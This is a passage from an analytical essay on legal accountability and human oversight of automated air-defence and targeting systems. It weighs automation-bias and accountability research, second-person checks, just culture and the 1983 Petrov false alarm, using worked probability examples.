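Gerald Mako is more hopeful in *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026). He argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon with serious and foreseeable defects could be liable for a war crime under this doctrine. But he also writes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies. The second claim fits the current Article 28 better, and the first is easier to defend as a proposal for changing the law.

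An operator is easier to hold responsible under national military law. In the United States, a service member commits dereliction if she neglects a duty that she knows or reasonably should know about. Negligent homicide is an unlawful killing through simple negligence, without intent to kill. Neither offence requires the victims to be civilians, so both can apply when an operator shoots down a friendly aircraft. A commander can also reprimand an operator or end her career without a trial.

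In 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The Air Force charged one of the pilots with negligent homicide and dereliction but later dropped the charges. It also tried an officer from the crew of a radar aircraft for dereliction, and the court martial acquitted him. Negligence is therefore easier to charge than a war crime, but the charge does not guarantee a conviction.

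Discipline is even easier to impose. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Hathaway and Khan report that the military disciplined 16 service members but charged none of them with a crime, because it found that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital.

### One wrong shot in ten seconds

Suppose a sergeant operates a battery under management by consent during a war. The computer labels a track as a cruise missile heading for a barracks and gives her ten seconds to approve the shot. She approves it, but the object is an airliner, and everyone on board dies. Her legal position depends on what she saw and thought before she approved the shot.

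| What she knew | War crime under the Rome Statute | War crime under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test | US negligence offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the display or radio contradicted the label | No | No | No |
| A civilian code was on the display, but she did not look | No | Probably not, because she was unaware of the risk | Possible |
| She saw the code, thought the track might be an airliner, and fired anyway | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
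| She knew it was an airliner | Yes | Yes | A murder charge is more likely |

If she had seen the code, the prosecution would still have to prove that the risk she took was unjustifiable, and the law doesn't specify how likely a mistake must be for that. She might testify that she thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the track was an airliner, and that 200 soldiers were asleep in the barracks. Some judges would find her decision defensible, but few would if she had thought there was a 50% chance.

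Proving violations during an armed conflict is also hard, even in flagrant cases (Nasu, 2025). A log can record that the civilian code appeared on the display for six seconds, but it cannot show whether the sergeant noticed it, which is the difference between negligence and recklessness.

An operator is therefore unlikely to be convicted of a war crime unless she had a good idea of what she was shooting at. This weakens the claim that international criminal law puts the blame on the operator, since its intent requirements protect someone misled by a machine. If the law helps to create a moral crumple zone, it probably does so through courts martial, disciplinary boards and national trials like the one in Tehran. These proceedings can find her at fault just for neglecting a duty or disobeying an order.

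### When trusting the computer is reasonable

The same protection also draws the opposite complaint, that nobody will ever be at fault. Suppose the computer is right 99 times in 100, and an operator has ten seconds and no other source of information. A reasonable commander in her place would trust it, and the more accurate the computer is, the easier that decision is to defend. Over 1,000 engagements, the computer will be wrong about ten times, and each time the decision to trust it will have been reasonable.

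The NATO bombing report gives this argument some support. Its committee thought that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* cites the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who says that a tool's design can influence what counts as a reasonable decision. If an engineer removes an uncertain reading from a display, the commander has one less reason to hesitate.

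Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will make some mistakes for which nobody is criminally responsible. He argues that the same is already true under the law when soldiers make honest mistakes or a missile malfunctions. He thinks this counts against autonomous weapons only if they make such mistakes more often than people do.

In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative*, the legal scholar Marta Bo objects that nobody can make this comparison properly because armies lack good statistics on human targeting errors. She also thinks it makes little sense to count human and machine errors separately when each contributes to the other. If a computer following a programmer's rules mislabels a target and a sergeant approves the label, the error is partly human and partly mechanical.

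Relying on the computer is also less reasonable than 99 per cent accuracy in a test suggests. Suppose a computer correctly labels 99 per cent of missiles and 99 per cent of aircraft. In a test with 500 of each, it labels 495 missiles correctly and mistakes 5 aircraft for missiles, so 99 per cent of its missile labels are right. Over a busy air corridor with 10 missiles and 990 aircraft, it will on average label 9.9 missiles correctly and mistake 9.9 aircraft for missiles. Half of its missile labels are then wrong because aircraft far outnumber missiles, even though the computer is as accurate as it was in the test.

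A sergeant at the console may not know how many aircraft are in the region, but the commander who put the battery there should. If the commander treats the 99 per cent from the test as a reason to trust each label, he is using the information unreasonably. Bo adds the related point that an accuracy rate from one sample of data may not hold in new circumstances. The reply is therefore a better excuse for the operator than for the people who chose the setting and decided what to tell her.

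The same applies when an army knows that its system makes mistakes. Israeli personnel who used Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, reportedly approved targets in about 20 seconds each. Mako gives Lavender's error rate as 10 per cent. If so, whoever approved the procedure knew that about one target in ten would be wrong, and could hardly claim to be surprised by each mistake. Lavender was used for planned bombing, so the lack of time resulted mostly from how the army organised the work rather than from an immediate threat such as an incoming missile.

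### Judging the earlier choices

Many proposals therefore focus on the months before the decision rather than the last ten seconds. The law already covers some earlier choices. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and the duty to take precautions applies to planners. But it is difficult to convict an individual for those choices.

Bo expects criminal law to move from punishing people who directly commit war crimes towards punishing those who fail to prevent them. It would also rely less on intent and more on whether someone could foresee the risk. She asks when programmers and officials who review weapons under Article 36 could be criminally responsible. She also borrows Jonathan Kwik's useful term "forced error" for a human mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. A wrong shot by an operator with a misleading display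 and no radio might be a forced error, and an investigator would then look for whoever approved the display or sent the battery out without a radio.

Causation is harder to prove when more time passes between the choice and the death. The tests, the purchase, the training, the commander's choice of mode and the operator's approval all come between an engineer's faulty rule and a wrong shot. Each person can say that someone after them might have stopped it. Courts often deal with this by asking whether the final result was foreseeable, but Bo warns that some machine-learning systems may be too opaque for that question to have an answer.

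The move towards omissions could also make the operator's position worse. Under management by exception, she is the person whose failure to act comes immediately before the shot. A rule against inadequate supervision might reach the commander who left her with 40 tracks to watch, but a prosecutor could more easily use it against her. A court applying such a rule would first need to ask whether she had a real opportunity to intervene. Bo noted in 2025 that no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system, so it is unknown how courts would apply the rule.

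Heller thinks that having many people involved may make it easier to find someone guilty. In his example, an autonomous weapon kills police officers because it cannot distinguish their uniforms from soldiers'. The programmer who tested the weapon knew this, but the officer who activated it did not. Heller argues that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. A prosecutor could thus pursue people further up the chain because of what they knew. But aiding normally requires somebody else to have committed the crime, and the officer who activated the weapon is innocent. A prosecutor might have to argue instead that the programmer used that officer as an unwitting instrument.

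Heller's argument about repeated failures is stronger. He writes that an operator who kept using a weapon he knew had behaved unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance. The same reasoning applies to commanders. A first misidentification near an air corridor may surprise an officer, but if he hears of it and keeps the same battery in the same mode, he can foresee a second.

Some of these ideas appear in an April 2026 text by the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, quoted in the JURIST commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Under the text, states would ensure that people can anticipate a weapon's effects, that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission, and that it stays within a defined area. These duties fall mostly on the people who choose and set up a weapon. Elliot Winter, who wrote the commentary, objects that the text includes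 too little about how far an operator should be able to intervene.

Hathaway and Khan argue that punishing more individuals would do little about errors that come from faulty systems. They base this on more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties, which show similar failures recurring. International courts judge one incident at a time, so a mistake that looks excusable on its own may be part of a pattern that no trial examines. Hathaway and Khan would put more weight on the state's duty to correct a system that keeps producing the same mistake.

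### Making the state pay

A state that breaks the law of war has to make full reparation, which can include compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of Flight MH17. But if an attack was lawful and the mistake reasonable, the state has no such duty, and the victims' families depend on its goodwill.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Bo quotes, calls this a "built-in accountability gap" in the law of armed conflict. In *War Torts* (2022), she proposes an international system requiring states to pay for civilian harm from unlawful and lawful acts of war. A tort is a civil wrong for which someone owes compensation. Under such a system, the family of an airline passenger would have to prove that the state's missile killed him, but not that the sergeant was careless.

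If states had to pay compensation regardless of fault, there could be less pressure to find a guilty operator. The cost would also fall on the institution that chose the radar, the training and the mode. Suppose a state expects to pay an average of 30 million dollars a year for wrongly destroyed airliners. A direct link to air traffic control that costs 10 million a year and prevents half of those losses would save the state a net 5 million a year. Without liability, the link would only add to the defence budget.

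Under the war torts proposal, a rich state might treat payments as the price of continuing as before, and a poor or defeated one might not pay. Compensation also wouldn't stop an army from disciplining the sergeant afterwards, especially if it wants to show that it has dealt with the problem. And because war torts concern civilians, they wouldn't compensate the families of pilots killed by friendly fire.

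Mako identifies two practical obstacles to claims of this kind. States usually have immunity in foreign courts, and a weapon's design and training data may be classified, so victims may be unable to show what went wrong. He suggests compulsory logs of what a system did, and testing and certification before deployment. A log would help a court reconstruct the ten seconds at the console. To judge the earlier choices, the court would also need the test results and the warnings officers received before they put the battery into service.

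## The objection that a formal check still deters and catches errors

A log of the ten seconds at the console matters only if somebody has to answer for them. Defenders of the human check think this prospect makes crews more careful. They can accept that operators often judge targets badly and are sometimes blamed unfairly. Even so, a veto that stops six wrong shots in twenty, as in the earlier calculation, saves six aircraft. Having to approve a launch may also keep a crew from firing in a panic.

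The defenders' best argument concerns how the operator prepares, not what she can do in ten seconds. If she is held responsible for every shot, she has a reason to learn the local air corridors before her shift, test the radio link and ask which equipment is faulty. Asking about faulty equipment could have helped the crew that took over on the Gettysburg, who didn't know their identification equipment was unreliable. Blame would then be how the check prevents mistakes rather than the purpose of the operator's role, and the critics' conclusion would not follow.

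However, blame encourages care only where care makes a difference. If no amount of preparation would have revealed the mistake, the threat of punishment gives an operator a reason to avoid the posting rather than prepare for it.

### Nine reasons to keep a person in the loop

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person to take part in an algorithm's decision. Their list covers hospitals and courts as well as weapons. The last column of the table below applies it to a missile battery.

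| Role | What the person is there to do | At a missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adapt a general rule to an unusual case, or counter bias | Stop a shot at a friendly aircraft |
| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it fails | Switch modes when the radar shows false tracks |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate | Explain why the battery fired |
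| Dignitary | Show respect for the people the decision affects | Ensure that a person decides before an aircrew dies |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Face the board of inquiry |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | Let a ministry say that people remain in control |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Approve each launch separately |
| Warm body | Keep a job that a machine might take | Keep the crew's posts |
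| Interface | Help other people use the system | Relay track data to headquarters |

One person can fill several roles at once. The "warm body" role is meant to protect jobs, whereas Hawley used the same term for an operator who is present but contributes little.

The power a person needs depends on their role. Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies decisions must understand them but need not be able to change them. For someone there only to absorb liability, "mere powerless presence" may be enough. An army that says its operators correct errors has therefore committed to giving them the time and information to do so. If it gives them neither, that failure is better evidence for the critics' claim than a list of operators who took the blame.

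A human check caught errors at Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency's automated system accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93 per cent of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a person had reviewed the case. This was not an experiment, so the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. The reviewers also made many errors even without the time pressure of an approaching missile.

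Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that adding a person to a system simply combines human strengths with the machine's. Automation changes the person's job, often into one that people do badly, such as watching for rare failures. They also note that respect for dignity does not require a human to decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile. It arguably does when the computer has labelled an airliner as a missile, but an operator who approves the shot without knowing who is aboard shows the passengers little of that respect.

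### Do people check more when they have to answer for it?

The most direct evidence for the objection comes from *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They again used a flight simulation with an imperfect aid, but this time required some participants to justify their strategies and results. According to Cummings, these participants missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and did better on the task as a whole. They improved when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

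A smaller study used a task closer to the operator's job. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance. That suggests accountability can make up for an unreliable aid, though each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students.

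The results with professional pilots are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

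This fits a result in Skitka's NASA report. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more of the events it failed to announce (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is perfect) and followed more of its wrong instructions (0.66). This gives some support to the link between a weaker sense of responsibility and worse checking, which the Brussels experiment did not test. But the correlations don't show that feeling less responsible caused the worse checking. Conscientious people may both feel more responsible and check more, and the students answered the question after their flights, when some may have been rationalizing their mistakes.

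One explanation for the pilots' results is that they already answer to an airline and a regulator, so an experimenter's demand adds little. The same is probably true of a soldier at a console. If so, the studies of students overestimate what an army would gain by threatening its operators with more blame.

Teaching people how a machine fails may work better. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 93 people assessed job applicants using a computer's scores. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its scores more thoroughly, but those only reminded of their responsibility did not. Similarly, in another flight simulation, Skitka found that students who had learned about the two typical automation errors followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling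 students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly help, nor did adding "Verify" to each message.

### The conditions for better judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder, and that thinking harder does not always help. People are most likely to examine their own reasoning if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people decided rather than just the outcome.

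An air defence operator meets some of these conditions. She knows before her shift that she may have to explain a shot, and a board of inquiry is usually well informed and entitled to ask. But she can often guess what her superiors want. A captain in the Gulf after the Stark inquiry would have known that the Navy expected ships to defend themselves. Boards of inquiry also tend to meet only after disasters, so a crew that fires without checking and happens to hit a missile may never have to explain itself.

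An operator with ten seconds to decide has no time for the extra thought that accountability is supposed to encourage. Accountability can still change how operators prepare beforehand, and perhaps the order in which a trained operator looks at the display. Suppose two operators each have ten seconds, and one has practised checking a track's height and radio reply first because an instructor always asks about them. She may see a friendly reply in three seconds, while the other is still reading the computer's label.

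An army could come closer to the right conditions by reviewing a random sample of drills and engagements, including successful ones, and asking which checks the crew made. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments on this kind of accountability and describes its benefits and the blind spots in the research. But an operator at a console may learn to complete the checks an instructor will ask about and miss a clue that is not on the list.

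### When a second check helps

Armies often add another check by requiring a second person to agree. This helps only if the two people's mistakes are at least partly independent. Let *m* be the probability that each person misses a wrong shot, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). The probability that both miss it is

*P* = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

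If two people check every shot and each misses 40 per cent of the wrong ones, 16 per cent of wrong shots will get past both when their misses are unrelated. That rises to 40 per cent if they always miss the same shots, because the second person then catches no errors that the first missed.

A shared display raises *ρ*. Suppose that in 30 of 100 wrong shots the display shows no sign of the mistake. Two operators using it will both miss all 30. If each also independently misses one in seven of the other 70, each misses 40 in total, as before. Together they still miss about 31, because the second operator can catch only mistakes that the display reveals. She prevents about 9 wrong shots, instead of the 24 she would prevent if her misses were unrelated to the first operator's.

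The second check also has drawbacks. If either person can stop the shot, and each wrongly stops 2 per cent of shots at real threats, the pair may stop almost 4 per cent. If they check one after the other, they have to share the ten seconds.

Skitka tested whether a second crew member reduced errors. In the experiment, 144 students flew as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons, and both students were responsible for watching the instruments. The co-pilot also solved multiplication problems, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, crews followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Pairs did not do better than individuals by a statistically reliable margin. If each student in a pair had independently followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions, and either could have stopped the mistake, the pairs would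 have followed fewer than two of the six.

The instruments on the students' screen were always right, so a misleading display did not cause their errors. Both students saw the same instruction from the aid, and each may have relied on the other to check it. A study of two-person crews of real pilots also found automation errors, but it did not include pilots working alone for comparison.

A more independent check would use another sensor, or a person who has not seen the computer's label. In 1988, the captain of another ship, the Sides, correctly judged that the airliner was not a threat. His judgement was independent of the Vincennes crew's mistakes, but it saved nobody because he did not object over the radio. Connecting ships and batteries more closely makes such a warning easier to send, but it can make the checks less independent. If one battery's label appears automatically on the next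 battery's screen, two crews may seem to agree when only one computer has classified the track.

Another of Skitka's studies suggests how a display could help. Seventy students imagined that their aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. When students knew how reliable each source was and saw both messages equally clearly, they generally followed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow a computer's wrong instructions mostly do so because they haven't looked at other evidence, not because they have dismissed it. The students had no deadline and no lives were at stake, but the result gives designers a reason to show a friendly radio reply next to the computer's label rather than on another screen.

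### When a check makes other people careless

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is a well-known case against relying on formal checks. Green examined more than forty policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, so the policies create a false sense of security. Crootof and colleagues quote his conclusion that oversight rules often "legitimize" faulty algorithms without addressing their problems. Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it.

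His argument counters the claim that even a weak check is better than none. In the earlier calculation, the operator stopped 6 of 20 wrong shots. But if designers test the software less because they expect her to catch mistakes, the number of wrong shots might rise to 30. At the same rate, she would stop 9 and 21 friendly aircraft would be lost, one more than with proper testing and no operator. The policies Green examines mostly concern decisions such as welfare and policing, so they cannot show how much weapon designers relax their testing. The Army's treatment of Patriot crews, as Hawley describes it, at least suggests that an institution can assume too much about the operator.

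Operators may also relax. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a Tech Policy Press essay by a researcher on the subject, reports that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. This is especially a problem for a veto that an operator rarely has reason to use.

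*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies how human checks fail and finds that the causes are often beyond the control of the person doing the checking. It argues that British and European rules favour some arrangements that may not work, and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility in ways that avoid "scapegoating".

### Errors that nobody reports

Many airlines and aviation regulators follow a principle called "just culture", under which people who report honest mistakes escape punishment but those who are grossly negligent or break rules on purpose do not. The reasoning is that people hide errors they expect to be punished for, so investigators learn of a fault only from an accident. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 protecting air traffic controllers who reported their own errors, the number of reports rose sharply. The increase shows that controllers had previously kept many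 errors to themselves, though it does not prove that flying became safer.

The same problem could affect a battery. Suppose its computer mislabels 20 friendly aircraft in a year, and operators stop 18 of the shots, often at the last moment. If they report all 18, the commander can see that the classification rules are failing. If they report only two because they fear questions about why they nearly fired, he may think the rules work well until the battery shoots down a friendly aircraft. Fear of blame would make each operator a little more careful, but it would also hide the faults that led her to nearly fire.

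Punishment can also distort what people say after an accident. In experiments, people who have to justify themselves to an audience with known views often adopt those views. A commentary on Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, argues that investigations after incidents create this situation, so people give accounts that protect themselves rather than true ones. Honest witnesses can be unreliable too. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots sometimes "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared. A board that relies on an operator's memory of a ten-second event may learn less than it thinks, even if it promises her immunity.

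### Firing, or holding back, out of fear

Fear of blame can also change the decision. Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. An operator might similarly choose the action that is easier to defend, even when she thinks it is worse.

Let *p* be the probability, in the operator's own judgement, that a track is friendly. Using the earlier symbols, a wrong shot costs *F* and a missed threat costs *T*. An operator who wants the least harm on average should stop the shot if

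*p* > *T* / (*F* + *T*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should stop the shot whenever she thinks the track is more likely friendly than not. But if she expects a penalty four times as severe for letting a missile through as for shooting down a friendly aircraft, then to protect herself she will stop the shot only when she thinks the track is more than 80 per cent likely to be friendly. She will let the battery fire at a track she thinks is 70 per cent likely to be friendly. If the penalties are reversed, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, and she will stop a shot at a track she thinks is 75 per cent likely to be a missile.

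Heavier penalties for both mistakes do not solve this problem, because the threshold for firing depends on the ratio of the two penalties. That ratio can change after each disaster. The reprimands after the Stark gave captains a reason to fire, and a prison sentence for shooting down an airliner gives operators a reason to wait. When the crew's own battery seems to be the target, fear of death probably outweighs any penalty.

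No study has measured how often air defence crews decide defensively, so the evidence comes from other kinds of work. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountable participants did not always give the most weight to the most accurate information, and sometimes favoured what the people they answered to would accept. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, also cite research in which people made worse decisions because they anticipated a third party's preferences. Hall's (2015) review of the field lists wasted resources and flawed staff evaluations among the effects of accountability.

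According to *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022), people who work with a system much more capable than themselves may interfere more than they should. Managers may also blame them for a bad outcome even when they were right to trust the system. An operator who expects that blame has another reason to interfere.

### Deterring the people who had time

The threat of blame can deter not only the operator at the console but also the people who train her, choose her equipment and put the battery into service. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, traces overreliance on automation to users, technical design and organisations. A penalty aimed at the operator affects the user but has almost no effect on design or organisations.

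A formal check may even protect errors from being corrected. Crootof and colleagues describe the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain in August 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let one helmsman take over the steering from another without either realising it. Only tiny print showed which station had control. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, though he eventually pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system is known to have faced consequences. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version, although it later decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical ones.

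Boeing's 737 Max shows that a system's manufacturer can also be held to account. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found that the automated flight controls were flawed and that Boeing had misled the regulator about them, which left pilots without proper training. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge. Such a penalty gives a manufacturer a reason to fix a display, which penalizing a pilot could not do, but this one came only after both crashes.

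*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes making such consequences more routine by shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it who design and supply AI products. That proposal concerns civil law, and military contractors often have protections that ordinary manufacturers lack. But the reasoning also applies to officers, because an officer who changes a faulty classification rule or moves a battery away from an air corridor can prevent every wrong shot that would have followed, not just the one an operator could stop.

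Lerner and Tetlock's conditions also suit that officer better. He can learn, before he chooses a mode, that he will have to explain his choice, and he has hours to examine the air traffic, ask about faulty equipment and record his reasons. Investigators can then judge those reasons even if no aircraft is lost. An army that wants to make people careful by attaching a name to a shot has more to gain from having the officer sign the order that puts the battery into automatic mode than from having an operator press a button in the last ten seconds.

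## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 as evidence

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, dismissed a computer's warning of an American nuclear attack. His decision is a famous example for people who want to keep a person at the console. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, writes that Petrov's actions demonstrated "the critical role of human judgment". Imbrie and Buchanan, in *Hitting the Books*, write that he was unsure whether to believe the warning, even though the computer rated it at its highest level of confidence. If he could catch a false alarm under pressure, an operator with a veto could presumably do the same at a missile battery.

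### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellites, called Oko ("Eye"), watched American missile fields for the infrared light of rocket exhaust, and a computer worked out whether a signal was a launch. The Soviet military had accepted the system into service only nine months earlier. Tensions were also high because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, killing all 269 people on board.

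Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov described what followed in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* thirty years later. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the warning changed to "missile strike".

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs what the crew did. They checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the picture from the satellite's sensors showed no missiles. Petrov then told the command centre of the early-warning army, the next level up, that he thought the alarm was false.

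According to the Arms Control Association, Petrov later said that he had refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, writes that the system sent the alarm up automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff. Podvig's version seems more likely, partly because Petrov's own account suggests that the General Staff were calling him for more information. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) notes this. On that version, Petrov gave his superiors an opinion about a warning they already had, rather than withholding the only warning.

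Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarm. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. They present this as a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the next year, when it began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle. A high-level commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. Podvig takes this from the memoirs of General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence units.

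### What depends on Petrov's memory

Hardly any documents about Soviet nuclear accidents are available, so historians depend on memoirs and interviews. Votintsev first mentioned the incident publicly in 1993, according to PIR Center, a Russian research institute. Podvig thinks the best description is in David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), for which Hoffman interviewed Petrov. Votintsev's account supports the claims that there was an alarm and an investigation. But the "highest" reliability rating, the time Petrov took and his reasons for doubting the alarm seem to rest on Petrov's word alone.

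PIR Center finds that Petrov's interviews contradict each other. In some he said he was not allowed to use information from the operators who watched the monitors, and in others that their failure to confirm the launch helped him decide. He also described a red button with no wires attached, under a sealed metal cap, but Vasily Lata, a retired general, says the bunker never had one. Podvig, writing for his own Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. The contradictions do not affect the central claim that he reported the alarm as false, but they make his memory of what he was thinking less reliable.

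### Minutes to decide and no launch to stop

Petrov had much more time than an air defence operator. He told the Russian news agency TASS that he called his superiors after two minutes, and he told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think. He remembered sitting still for a few seconds after the siren, staring at the screen. A Patriot operator with ten seconds to veto a shot would lose a good part of that time if she paused for as long.

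His task also differed, because he had to assess and report a warning, not approve a weapon's shot. If he had fainted, the alarm would still have gone up the chain of command and no missile would have launched, whereas a battery in automatic mode fires even if its operator faints.

Sources disagree about how much assessment Petrov's job included. PIR Center argues that he only had to report the alarm and that the main warning centre was supposed to analyse it. On that account, he exceeded his duties by giving an opinion. Forden and colleagues, however, write that his own centre was responsible for validating warnings. Petrov said that the protocol required a decision based on the computer's readouts.

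Ground radars could check the satellite alarm independently, but probably not in time for Petrov's call. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30. A missile would therefore have flown for about 15 minutes before the radars detected it. Korducki, drawing on Hoffman, lists the lack of radar confirmation among Petrov's reasons for suspicion, but two minutes after the first alarm, the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. Either Petrov was still deciding much later than he told TASS, or he added this reason in hindsight.

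The visual check was available immediately, but it used the same satellites as the computer, so it could reveal a software error but perhaps not a sensor error. Petrov's superiors could wait for the radars, and he says his own doubts ended only after 23 minutes, when no missile had landed.

At least three levels of command stood between Petrov and a decision to act: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig explains that the leadership would first have had to issue a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners expected to lose many of their missiles in an attack and to retaliate with the rest, so they did not need to fire before the first warheads landed.

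Podvig concludes that Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war, but the BBC calls retaliation "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the satellites had reported hundreds of launches instead of five. Podvig's argument is better supported because he describes the actual procedure, though nobody knows whether frightened leaders would have followed it. In 2022 he considered it certain that someone higher up would have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he called this only likely.

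### Why five missiles looked wrong

Petrov doubted the alarm because he thought an attack without a preceding crisis was unlikely, and he expected a real one to involve far more missiles. As he later said, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also knew that the system was new and had produced false alarms before. He told the BBC that the alert was suspiciously clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that it could have passed them all under the conditions at the time.

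Most of these reasons come from what he knew before the siren sounded. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much such knowledge can matter:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (*a* / *b*)

Here *a* is the probability of getting this particular alarm during an attack, and *b* is the probability of getting it when there is no attack. Suppose that the probability of an American attack on any one night is 1 in 10,000, that 1 in 100 attacks would appear as only five missiles, and that the new system produces a false alarm of this kind on 1 night in 1,000. The odds of an attack after the alarm are then about 1/10,000 × (0.01 / 0.001), or 1 in 1,000. The alarm makes an attack ten times as likely, but still very improbable.

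The table compares this with two other invented situations. In the middle row, the officer has no reason to think five is an unusual number of missiles. In the last row, a ship is already under missile attack, and its computer reports another missile.

| Situation | Probability of an attack before the alarm | Probability of this alarm in a real attack (*a*) | Probability of this alarm otherwise (*b*) | Probability of an attack after the alarm |
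|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five missiles, when a real attack should involve hundreds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Five missiles, when that number is not surprising | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| A new missile warning on a ship already under attack | 1 in 5 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 82% |

The ship's computer gives false alarms 50 times as often as the satellite system, yet its warning is far more likely to be true, mainly because an attack was already likely before the warning. The ship's officer also can't use a small number of missiles as a sign of a false alarm. Two Exocets hit USS Stark, so an officer who dismissed a warning because it showed only one or two missiles would make a serious mistake.

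The calculation assumes that the satellites would not have reported only five missiles in an attack of hundreds. Podvig (2002) supports this assumption in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, where he judged that the system could detect a massive attack even though it was unreliable for single launches.

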